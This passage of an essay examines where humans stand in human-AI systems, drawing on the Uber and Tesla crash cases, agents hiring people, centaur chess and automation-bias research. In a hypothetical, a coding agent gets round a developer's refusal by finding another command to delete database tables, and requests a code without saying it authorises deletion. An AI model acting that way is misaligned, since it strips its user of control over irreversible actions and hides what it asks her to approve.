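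Vasquez could take control at any moment by steering or braking, although her job sounds like that of a backup part for the braking system. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time. Vasquez was streaming a television show and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB, which looks for causes and doesn't assign blame, named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

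According to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and in September 2020 Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. Billeaud and Snow (2023) reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

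Elish's idea fits this outcome only partly. Vasquez had enough control to prevent the crash or make it less severe, so some of the blame she received was justified. But a criminal charge against one driver is a poor way to divide fault between her and an employer that had removed the second operator and disabled the car's own emergency braking.

### How a jury divided the fault

A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, as one in Miami did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for his phone. He hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August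 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. They held the company liable for about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

Tesla appealed, and several groups filed briefs supporting it in July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief from three state attorneys general asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber objects to any legal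 duty on carmakers to adopt non-standard features. If the court agrees, manufacturers might find it easier to rely on drivers to compensate for what a system lacks without being held liable for it.

The Miami verdict shows that a jury can blame an inattentive driver and still hold the system's designer responsible for a share of the harm. The contrast with Tempe doesn't show that the law has turned against companies, because the Tempe case was a criminal prosecution of an employee and the Miami case was a lawsuit over a product that a customer drove.

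### Reverse centaurs and hired humans

Vasquez and McGee were at least nominally in charge of their cars. The writer Cory Doctorow uses the term "reverse centaur" for people who aren't in charge even in name. In chess, a centaur is a human and a computer working as one team. Doctorow uses the word for a person whom a machine assists, and a reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine and has to keep up with its pace. One of his examples is a delivery driver whose van has cameras that monitor the driver's eyes and mouth. The driver is there because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the door. Another is a radiologist whom a hospital keeps on to approve an AI's readings of scans at great speed and to take the blame for the mistakes.

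Doctorow criticizes employers, since a company sets the driver's quota. When people say that a machine directs the work, they often mean that a company directs it through a machine. This is less true of AI agents, which may choose for themselves what to ask of people and whom to ask.

In the March 2026 essay *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, Bhatt describes people as a "Human API". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request something from another. An insurer's agent, for example, can open a claim after a minor crash, but it needs the car's owner to photograph the dent. Bhatt contrasts a clinician who exercises authority by signing off on a treatment plan with one who only checks for a fever when prompted, and so does the job of a thermometer. Woods had described this role, the user as data gatherer, four decades earlier. Bhatt also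 describes a counterpart to the user as filter. An agent ranks job applicants and asks a person to approve its first choice, and that person then faces any claim of discrimination.

It is hard to tell how often agents hire people. RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can pay people to do physical tasks, opened in February 2026. *Rentahuman.ai is a stunt, but the architecture is real* (Whatcott, 2026) reported that over 400,000 people had signed up within weeks. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job ads, including one that offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. It also described an agent that helped run a convention and paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

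These figures amount to roughly 36 people for every ad, and an ad may not lead to a completed job. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. The company's profile on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions data collection for AI and robotics companies and an AI-managed laundromat, but describes these deployments as a way to learn how agents hire and coordinate workers. Agents do recruit people for paid work, but there is little sign so far that they do so often.

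Unpaid requests are probably far more common, because an agent makes one whenever it asks its own user for a photograph or a password. Some go to people who never chose to use an agent. Bhatt mentions an agent that reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients, which made whoever answered a source of data for it.

### Component or badly treated supervisor

Someone who counts pigeons for $30 an hour is a contractor. They can turn the job down or work for someone else, and their pay explains their actions better than the agent's goal does. If the handler of Köhler's police dog can use it as an instrument without the dog becoming part of the handler, an AI agent can use a person's labour without the person becoming part of the agent.

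Bad working conditions don't make someone a component either. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked a gauge they needed, and Vasquez had a monotonous job and no partner. But they could all act on their own judgement and change what happened, as the operators did when they made the accident worse.

A better test is whether the arrangement could use the person's judgement about how the work should be done or whether it should continue. A person is a supervisor, even if their employer treats them badly, if they have a workable way to change the result when they know something important that the machine's data leave out. They are serving as a component if they have no such way and the process still needs what they supply. By this test Vasquez was a supervisor. The physician who types facts into a program that ignores their judgement is a component while entering data, but becomes a supervisor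 again when deciding whether to follow the program's advice.

The test has no sharp threshold, because a person can be formally allowed to override the machine and still lose their job for doing so. The certainty a person needs before refusing makes sense for them gives a rough measure of this, and in the double bind it approaches 100 per cent as the penalty for a mistaken refusal grows. Someone who can safely refuse only when completely certain is hardly better off than someone who can't refuse at all.

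The developer could be in either position during the database move. Suppose the new server sends a six-digit code to her phone and the coding agent asks her to type it in. The job can't continue without the code, but anyone holding the phone, or a program that forwards messages, could supply it. She could stop the job by withholding the code, but she has a reason to consider this only if she knows what the code authorises. If the agent asks for the code without telling her that it authorises deleting the old database, she is serving as a component.

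Later the agent asks her to approve the deletion itself. She knows that the accountant's monthly report still depends on the old database. If she can refuse, and her refusal makes the agent change its plan, she is a supervisor. She is still a supervisor, though a badly treated one, even if her manager has told her that the shop must reopen in ten minutes and will hold any delay against her. But suppose the scaffold counts 30 seconds of silence as approval, and the agent responds to a refusal by finding another command that deletes the same tables without permission. Nothing she knows can then change the outcome. The process doesn't need her click either, so at this step she isn't even a component. If the shop blames her for the lost data, she has served only as a moral crumple zone.

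The idea of a single hybrid agent may fit a user who serves as a component better than one who supervises. Jørgensen and colleagues would count the user and the AI as one agent if a single goal predicted what both of them do. While the user types in codes without knowing what they are for, the AI's task predicts her actions quite well, because she brings no competing aim to them. But this is true only while she complies, and the prediction would fail if she learned what a code was for and withheld it.

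The difference also affects what the shop should do. A badly treated supervisor needs more time, better information and some protection from blame when a cautious refusal turns out to be unnecessary. More time wouldn't help someone whose refusals have no effect. The shop would have to make her refusals effective or stop holding her responsible for the result. Bhatt proposes that when an agent asks someone to confirm a decision in order to shift responsibility, the agent's developer should remain accountable, rather than the person who clicked "yes". This is fair to a user whose answer could change nothing. Applied to every approval, though, it would also excuse someone who had an hour to think, a clear account of the deletion and a working stop button, but approved it without looking. Dividing the fault, as the jury in *Benavides* did, can allow for both cases.

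## Whether the human improves on the AI alone

A developer whose refusals take effect can change how the database move goes, but she may make it worse, for example by refusing the one command that would have saved the day's orders. A well-known argument for treating the person as part of the agent applies only if she improves the result. According to this argument, if a human and a computer together do better than either does alone, the human must be supplying something the computer lacks. A description of the computer alone would then omit part of what produces the result, so the human is a functioning part of the agent.

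This argument for counting the human as part of the agent comes from centaur chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team. It depends on the result that Woods wanted from a joint system, J > max(H, M), meaning that the human and machine together do better than either would alone. If the computer would do just as well alone, the argument fails, though there may be other reasons to count the human as part of the agent.

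Chess is a good test of the argument because its aim never changes, every game has a clear result, and within a few decades computers went from weak opponents to ones no human could beat.

### Advanced chess and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he tried what he called advanced chess, in which both players may consult a computer during the game. In León, Spain, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

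In 2005 a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. Kasparov attributed their win to their process for working with the programs. He thought their skill at choosing which positions each program should examine more deeply outweighed both the grandmasters' knowledge of chess and the greater computing power of other entrants. He concluded that a weak human with a machine and a good process had done better than a strong computer alone, and better than a strong human with a machine and a poor process.

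One tournament can't show that process was the cause, since nobody had the amateurs play again with a different process. But if Kasparov was right, their contribution was closer to management than to chess. It was still work inside the team, and a better program could take it over by automatically selecting where to search more deeply.

### Comparing the moves

Freestyle teams mostly played other teams, so their results don't show how much better they were than their own engines (chess programs). The computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the quality of the moves instead. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he collected the games from eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, along with games that engines played against each other in the same years. He analysed them with Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013. An earlier version of the study used the engine Rybka 3,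 which might have favoured the many teams that played with older versions of Rybka.

Regan ranked 850 freestyle performances alongside 849 by engines, each covering at least 100 moves. The teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move. They took just under half of the top places when ranked by average error, meaning how much value each move lost according to Stockfish. This held whether or not Regan adjusted for the larger errors that players make when one side is well ahead.

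The teams' lead in matching Stockfish's moves may partly reflect the positions they reached. When only one move avoids disaster, any strong player will probably find it and so match Stockfish. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found that freestyle teams reached such positions significantly more often than engines did. The comparison of average error, however, may be unfair to the teams, because the engines with the lowest error had two hours for their first 40 moves and more time after that, while the teams had at most 90 minutes for the game plus 30 seconds a move.

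Regan and colleagues also estimated ratings from the moves, using a model that allows for how forcing each position is. They put the teams in three freestyle finals from 2007 and 2008 at about 3106, and leading engines of the same period at about 2985. Chess ratings work so that a player rated *d* points below an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half for a draw. A gap of 121 points means that the engines would score about 33 per cent against the teams. The engines' games tended to be longer, and when the researchers left out all moves after the sixtieth, the gap fell to 56 points and the engines' expected score rose to about 42 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that the teams were better than the engines in those years. It doesn't show that the humans made the whole difference, because the best teams reportedly used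 several programs at once. A fairer rival would have been a machine that also consulted several programs and chose between them.

Engines playing alone in 2013 had an estimated rating of 3083, close enough to the teams' 3106 that Regan and colleagues concluded the teams' lead had disappeared. But those teams had used engines from 2008. A team with 2013 engines might have kept some of its lead, and nobody held a freestyle event of comparable strength between 2008 and early 2014 that could have settled the question.

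### Correspondence chess and the end of winning

Correspondence chess gives better evidence about later years. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. The American player Wolff Morrow, interviewed in *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), said that someone who only copied a powerful engine could reach a fairly decent rating but not the top. Morrow had used the same computer since 2008. He played out the engine's suggestions, looked for alternatives, and made the engine analyze moves that neither he nor the engine had examined. He also said that draws were becoming more common and that this kind of chess wouldn't last much longer.

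Jon Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship, which ended in 2022. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to win by finding moves that engines had missed. In one game, a book on the opening gave only a continuation that engines rated highly but that led to a draw. He played a different rook move and reached an endgame he could win, though the engines of the time could not search far enough ahead to show this. By the world final, winning this way had become very hard. Edwards finished with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. In another game he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance a pawn. He believed he could force the pawn to advance again, but not within the 50 moves that the rules allow without a capture or a pawn move, and the game was drawn.

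Figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, show how rare wins have become in world finals. The last row comes from the ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025).

| World final | Years | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 136 | 120 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
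| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 93% |

The dip in the 32nd final is mostly due to one player, who lost 13 of his 16 games. Games between the other players produced only four wins. In the 33rd, all ten wins were due to the death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, during the event. The ten players who received those wins shared the title.

Draws between centaurs don't directly compare a centaur with an engine, since two people who each improved their engine's play by the same large amount would also draw. But the finalists surely differed in preparation and effort, and such differences used to decide games. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. If differences in preparation and effort no longer decide games, a human can add little to the result. Part of the reason is that nobody can do better than draw against an opponent who makes no serious mistake.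 Humans may be able to contribute for longer in work without such a limit.

### Cyborg periods

*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 essay based mostly on ideas from the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, suggests that many fields may change as chess did. In a field's human period, people clearly outperform AI. In its cyborg period, the two have different strengths and a team of both beats either alone. In its AI period, the human contribution is "negligible to negative". Fields may enter these periods at different times, some may skip the cyborg period, and some may never leave the human one. The essay puts chess, go and shogi in the AI period and suggests that programming was in a cyborg period at the time.

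A comment on the essay proposes identifying the period by how someone should spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period they should spend it all on people, and in the AI period all on AI, because moving even one dollar to human labour would make the result worse. In the cyborg period they should buy some of both, even if either became ten times cheaper or more expensive. Another comment, in a discussion of correspondence chess under the same essay, suggests that more hardware could now replace whatever the human adds, which would put chess in the AI period for most practical purposes.

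This test is stricter than the centaur argument, which compares a pair with the same AI working alone. A pair could beat its own AI but lose to the larger AI system that the human's wages would have paid for. In the database job, the shop could spend its next $100 on another hour of the developer's attention or on several more copies of the agent to check that every order has arrived. If the copies would catch more missing orders, a sensible manager would pay for them. The developer can still be a working part of the agent even if the copies are better value.

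### Whether a person can always copy the AI

A human-AI pair could always do at least as well as its AI alone, because the human could do whatever the AI suggests. A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* uses this reasoning to argue that a chess pair can't do worse than its AI. But the pair can still do worse if the human doesn't reliably know when to copy the AI.

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and is right in 950. A person reviews its answers, overrides 100 of them and is right in 70 of those 100. Whether this helps depends on which cases the person chose. If M is the number the AI gets right alone, a the number of overridden cases in which the AI was right, and h the number in which the human is right, the pair gets

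J = M − a + h.

If the overrides are unrelated to where the AI errs, about 95 of the 100 overrides replace a right answer. Since 70 of the overrides are correct, the pair gets 950 − 95 + 70 = 925 right, 25 fewer than the AI alone. But if the person overrides 40 of the AI's 50 errors, only 60 of the overrides replace a right answer, and the pair gets 950 − 60 + 70 = 960 right, 10 more than the AI alone.

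The person is right in 70 per cent of the overrides both times, so the results differ only because of which cases they override. To match the AI alone, their overrides must include 30 of its 50 errors, whereas overrides chosen at random would include about five. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can therefore still improve on it, but only if they are much better than chance at telling when it is wrong.

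If the person copies every answer from the AI, the pair scores 950, the same as the AI alone, but the person no longer contributes anything. Defending the centaur argument on the grounds that the human can copy therefore protects the pair's score but gives up the reason for including the human.

People who see an AI's answers sometimes score lower than they would have by copying them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answers 69 per cent. When the experiment used photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people alone scored 81 per cent and people who saw the AI's answers scored 90 per cent. The paper suggests that people who are good at a task are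 also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

### What the experiments up to 2023 found

The hotel and bird results come from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These yielded 370 comparisons. To combine scores on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

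g = (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores.

The human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines very different results. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. There was a loss of 0.27 on tasks in which people chose between fixed options and a gain of 0.19 on tasks in which they created something, though the gain is based on only 34 comparisons, too few to rule out an effect of zero. Approving or refusing a command is a choice between fixed options, while rewriting the agent's plan is closer to creating something. If the pattern carries over, the developer is more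 likely to improve the move by editing the plan than by judging the commands one at a time.

The loss from combining human and AI may not carry over to newer systems, because these experiments mostly tested older ones that classified images or predicted outcomes. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about supervising advanced AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The baseline is also harsh. The researchers could pick the better of human and AI after seeing both scores, whereas a business has to choose beforehand. When the two are about equally good, luck also tends to inflate the higher measured score slightly.

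Another objection is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people completed about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the human-AI pairs did slightly better than the better partner alone (*g* = 0.12), and without feedback they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero.

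The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. In those cases, *g* was −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it, though the second estimate is uncertain. An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive to someone who hasn't learned how often the AI is wrong. No study had varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the difference could have another cause. Still, late feedback is a weakness in the developer's position. If she approves the deletion of a table that the accountant's report needs, she may not find out until the end of the month, after she has approved hundreds of other commands.

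### Studies of generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models and image generators. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first analysis. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.53. They again did worse than the better of the human and the AI, with a *g* of −0.35 and an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This loss shrank to −0.20 when the researchers left out unusual experiments.

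AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers and a second AI system checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Mistakes could affect the results, though there is no obvious reason they would reproduce the earlier pattern. A bigger limitation is that only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so most research on working with generative AI can't show whether the human improved on it. And because the analysis includes only published, peer-reviewed papers, its models will usually be older than the ones people are using.

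Pairs did better against both baselines when the human and the AI had separate parts of the task, which is more encouraging for the centaur argument. The first meta-analysis had found only three experiments of this kind, too few to draw a conclusion. The newer finding is a correlation, but it makes sense that dividing the task would help. If the agent copies the tables and the developer finds out who still uses them, neither has to decide when to overrule the other.

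Some of the clearest individual trials come from medicine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those who could consult a language model and 74 per cent for those who could not, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians, so the physicians with access to it could have gained most of that by copying its answers. A later experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that radiology advice in a model's standard format raised physicians' accuracy by 5 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically reliable. The format of the advice made a large difference, so a disappointing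 result with one format doesn't mean that the same model can't help in another format.

Users' impressions are a poor substitute for such tests. Margondai and colleagues discuss a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on software they knew well. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools are now out of date, and current ones may well save time, but developers could still overestimate or underestimate how well they work with their agents.

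Results look more favourable to the pair when agents carry out long tasks. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working alone with agents working with a user on 397 tasks, including customer service, coding and research. Across five models, working with a user raised the share of tasks completed by an average of 8.4 percentage points. With GPT-4.1, success on research tasks rose from 13 to 67 per cent, but success on airline bookings fell from 16 to 10 per cent. The weakest model gained nothing, apparently because it couldn't use the help.

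The "users" in these tests were also language models, usually GPT-4.1, so the study is poor evidence about people. But when GPT-4.1 was both the agent and the user, the gain can't have come from the user's greater ability. A second look at the work may have helped, but the user also knew things that the agent did not. In one task, a customer wanted to change to the cheapest economy flights. The agent working alone kept the original business-class cabin and failed. When it worked with the user, it asked which cabin the customer wanted and succeeded.

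### Setting the goal without adding skill

The airline example suggests an objection to the whole centaur argument. The customer knew nothing about booking flights that the agent didn't know, and helped only by saying what they wanted. Margondai and colleagues distinguish deciding what to aim for and what counts as success from the skill of checking whether a piece of work is good. People often conflate the two as "judgement". Chess can measure only the second, because its rules already define winning. The same is true of experiments in which every case has a correct answer.

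Outside such settings, it may be unclear what "the AI alone" means. A coding agent with no instructions would not have moved the database at all. One comment on *Cyborg Periods* makes a similar point, that people who supply preferences and feedback would remain valuable even in an AI period, but leaves open whether a field should still count as being in its cyborg period because of them.

The evidence against centaurs can't show that the human is outside the agent, because a part of an agent need not be useful to it. The worst violinist in an orchestra is still in the orchestra, even if it would sound better without them. Nor does usefulness establish membership, since a client and a lawyer may win a case that neither could have won alone, and they are still two agents. When a human and an AI do better together than either does alone, that is a good reason to study them together and to keep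 the human involved. Showing that they form one agent requires the further evidence that Jørgensen and colleagues ask for, a single goal that predicts what both of them do.

A defender of the centaur argument could answer that a client also sets goals, but from outside the agent. A developer who tells the agent that no customer may lose an order and then goes home for the night has decided what counts as success, yet she looks like she is delegating. Her role looks less like delegation if she stays, learns that keeping every order would mean closing the shop for a day, and has to decide whether the orders or staying open matters more. She may add nothing to the agent's skill at moving databases, but the agent can't finish the job properly until she has chosen.

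## Whether the human checks the AI independently

A developer whose coding agent is moving a shop's database has to choose between keeping every order and keeping the shop open. To choose, she needs to know how the move is going, and most of what she knows comes from the agent. Even if she is worse than the agent at moving databases, she can make the job safer by catching some of its mistakes. Her check is independent if she is no more likely to miss a problem when the agent has missed it. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how people's checking changes when a machine advises them. They call the main problem automation bias, which means relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself.

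### Missing a problem and following bad advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it. Suppose the agent's report omits forty orders that failed to copy. If the developer reopens the shop because she saw no warning, she makes an omission error. If the agent recommends deleting the old database and she agrees, even though an order count on her other screen doesn't match, she makes a commission error.

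Complacency is a failure to monitor. An operator who rarely looks at an automated process is complacent even if the process runs perfectly and never gives advice. Complacency often causes omission errors, but people can make commission errors only when they have a recommendation to follow.

Relying on a good aid isn't a bias in itself, and a developer who verified all 300 steps would gain little from having an agent move the database. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) therefore counts an error as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the aid. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction is biased if the instruments show visible discrepancies, but not if there is no contrary evidence. The paper also excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload. So a bad approval alone doesn't show that the developer was biased.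 If the agent's summary left out the forty orders and she had no other way to count them, more vigilance wouldn't have helped.

People can also trust an aid too little. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes may stop using it even when it outperforms them. A developer who refuses a third of an agent's commands at random isn't checking the agent either, because the refusals don't depend on whether the commands are wrong.

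### Students and pilots

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could quickly check the aid against them.

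Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). Someone who assumed that people would be as watchful with the aid as without it would have underestimated the misses by a factor of more than 13. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

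Yet the aid improved the students' overall score. Those who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who didn't. The first figure breaks down as

83.03 + 3.56 + 2.08 = 88.67,

where the terms are the students' correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly, the six it missed and the six it got wrong. Someone who simply obeyed the aid would have scored 88, so it may look as if the students added almost nothing. In fact they corrected between five and six of its 12 mistakes, but also failed to respond correctly to about five of the events it had handled properly. An overall score can therefore conceal a good deal of checking. It can also conceal how much worse people do when the aid fails, which matters most to anyone who is relying on them as a safeguard.

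Students pressing buttons for course credit had little at stake, but professional pilots made similar errors. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which an automated checklist for a simulated engine fire contained an instruction to shut down the engine that wasn't burning. Three-quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Mosier, Skitka and Heers later tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays. When describing their decisions afterwards, these pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A developer who sincerely reports having checked the order count may be making the same mistake, so the shop would do better to look for the query in the log.

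### Why people stop looking

One explanation for automation bias is that people save effort by relying on an aid that is usually right. Another is that they trust the aid more than it deserves. Jovchevski and colleagues think that each explanation fits some cases. They call the bias weak when people follow the aid without looking at the contrary evidence, and strong when people have seen that evidence and follow the aid anyway. They cite an example of strong bias from the 2003 Iraq War, when US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The operators acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

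Too much trust can't fully explain why students in the experiment checked the aid too little, because they underrated it. The aid announced 94 per cent of events, but the students who used it thought it announced only about 81 per cent. However, those who thought it gave more bad instructions made fewer errors, and those who felt it had taken responsibility off them made more.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and explained their results mainly by how people allocate attention. When people have several things to do, they attend to the tasks that won't get done otherwise, such as keeping a joystick on target, because the automated task seems not to need them. The aid is usually right, so reduced checking rarely has bad consequences at first, and people gradually learn to check even less. They may also look at the correct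 gauge without taking in what it shows. On this account, omission and commission errors partly share a cause with complacency. The review found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, which is the main difficulty for the attention account. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found it in tasks such as reading heart traces with a computer's help. A defender can reply that even a single task requires people to divide their attention between the computer's answer and the trace. This reply makes the account harder to test, because almost any error could then count as a lapse of attention.

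According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the person's own analysis, and when it doesn't indicate how confident it is in each case. A proposed command with an approval button under it has both features. The developer also often has other work open in another window, just as the students had a joystick to attend to.

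### Bainbridge's irony and the loss of skill

Someone who is paying attention may still be unable to judge what they see. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) points out that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including the hard cases and the job of watching for trouble. People learn to handle hard cases partly by doing the easy ones, which the machine now does. Operators also need a current picture of the process, which they build by controlling it and can't easily acquire in the few seconds after an alarm. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

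Lack of hands-on practice makes it harder for users to check an agent's work, as well as to take over from it. A developer who has moved twenty databases by hand may notice that a copy finished suspiciously fast, while someone who has only watched agents do it has little to compare it with. A more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes, but it also gives the user less practice at catching them.

Evidence from aviation supports part of this. Margondai and colleagues cite 2014 research in which automation had left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose faults and decide what to do next, all of which a supervisor must be able to do.

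The most discussed evidence from AI is the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After clinics introduced AI assistance, their doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths without AI fell by about a fifth. Besides the small number of doctors and the differences between the patients, Margondai and colleagues list several reasons for doubt. The study didn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, the stage when they look for growths. The number of growths found per procedure and the detection of advanced ones didn't fall significantly, as they probably would have if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial also found that this type of AI assistance didn't improve detection, which makes it less obvious why doctors would come to depend on it.

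The study is therefore a reason to measure skills before and after introducing AI, but it is weak evidence that AI caused a loss of skill. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to work without AI for several months, then test both groups without it on comparable patients. It would also need to separate loss of skill from loss of effort, because a doctor used to an on-screen marker might search less carefully without it but still be able to recognise a growth.

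### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Experimenters can test whether doctors notice bad advice by planting errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

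The physicians who received sound recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those who received some flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. These averages cover all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the difference in the other three cases would be about 28 points. The physicians did not have to use the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of them consulted it.

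The trial had no group working without AI, so the physicians given flawed advice may have done worse partly because they lacked good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline without AI. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, but incorrect support lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

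The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, and saw a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

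| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison combines the benefit of good suggestions with the harm of bad ones, so it overstates the harm alone. The suggestions also didn't come from a real AI system, and the radiologists knew that their ratings wouldn't affect a patient.

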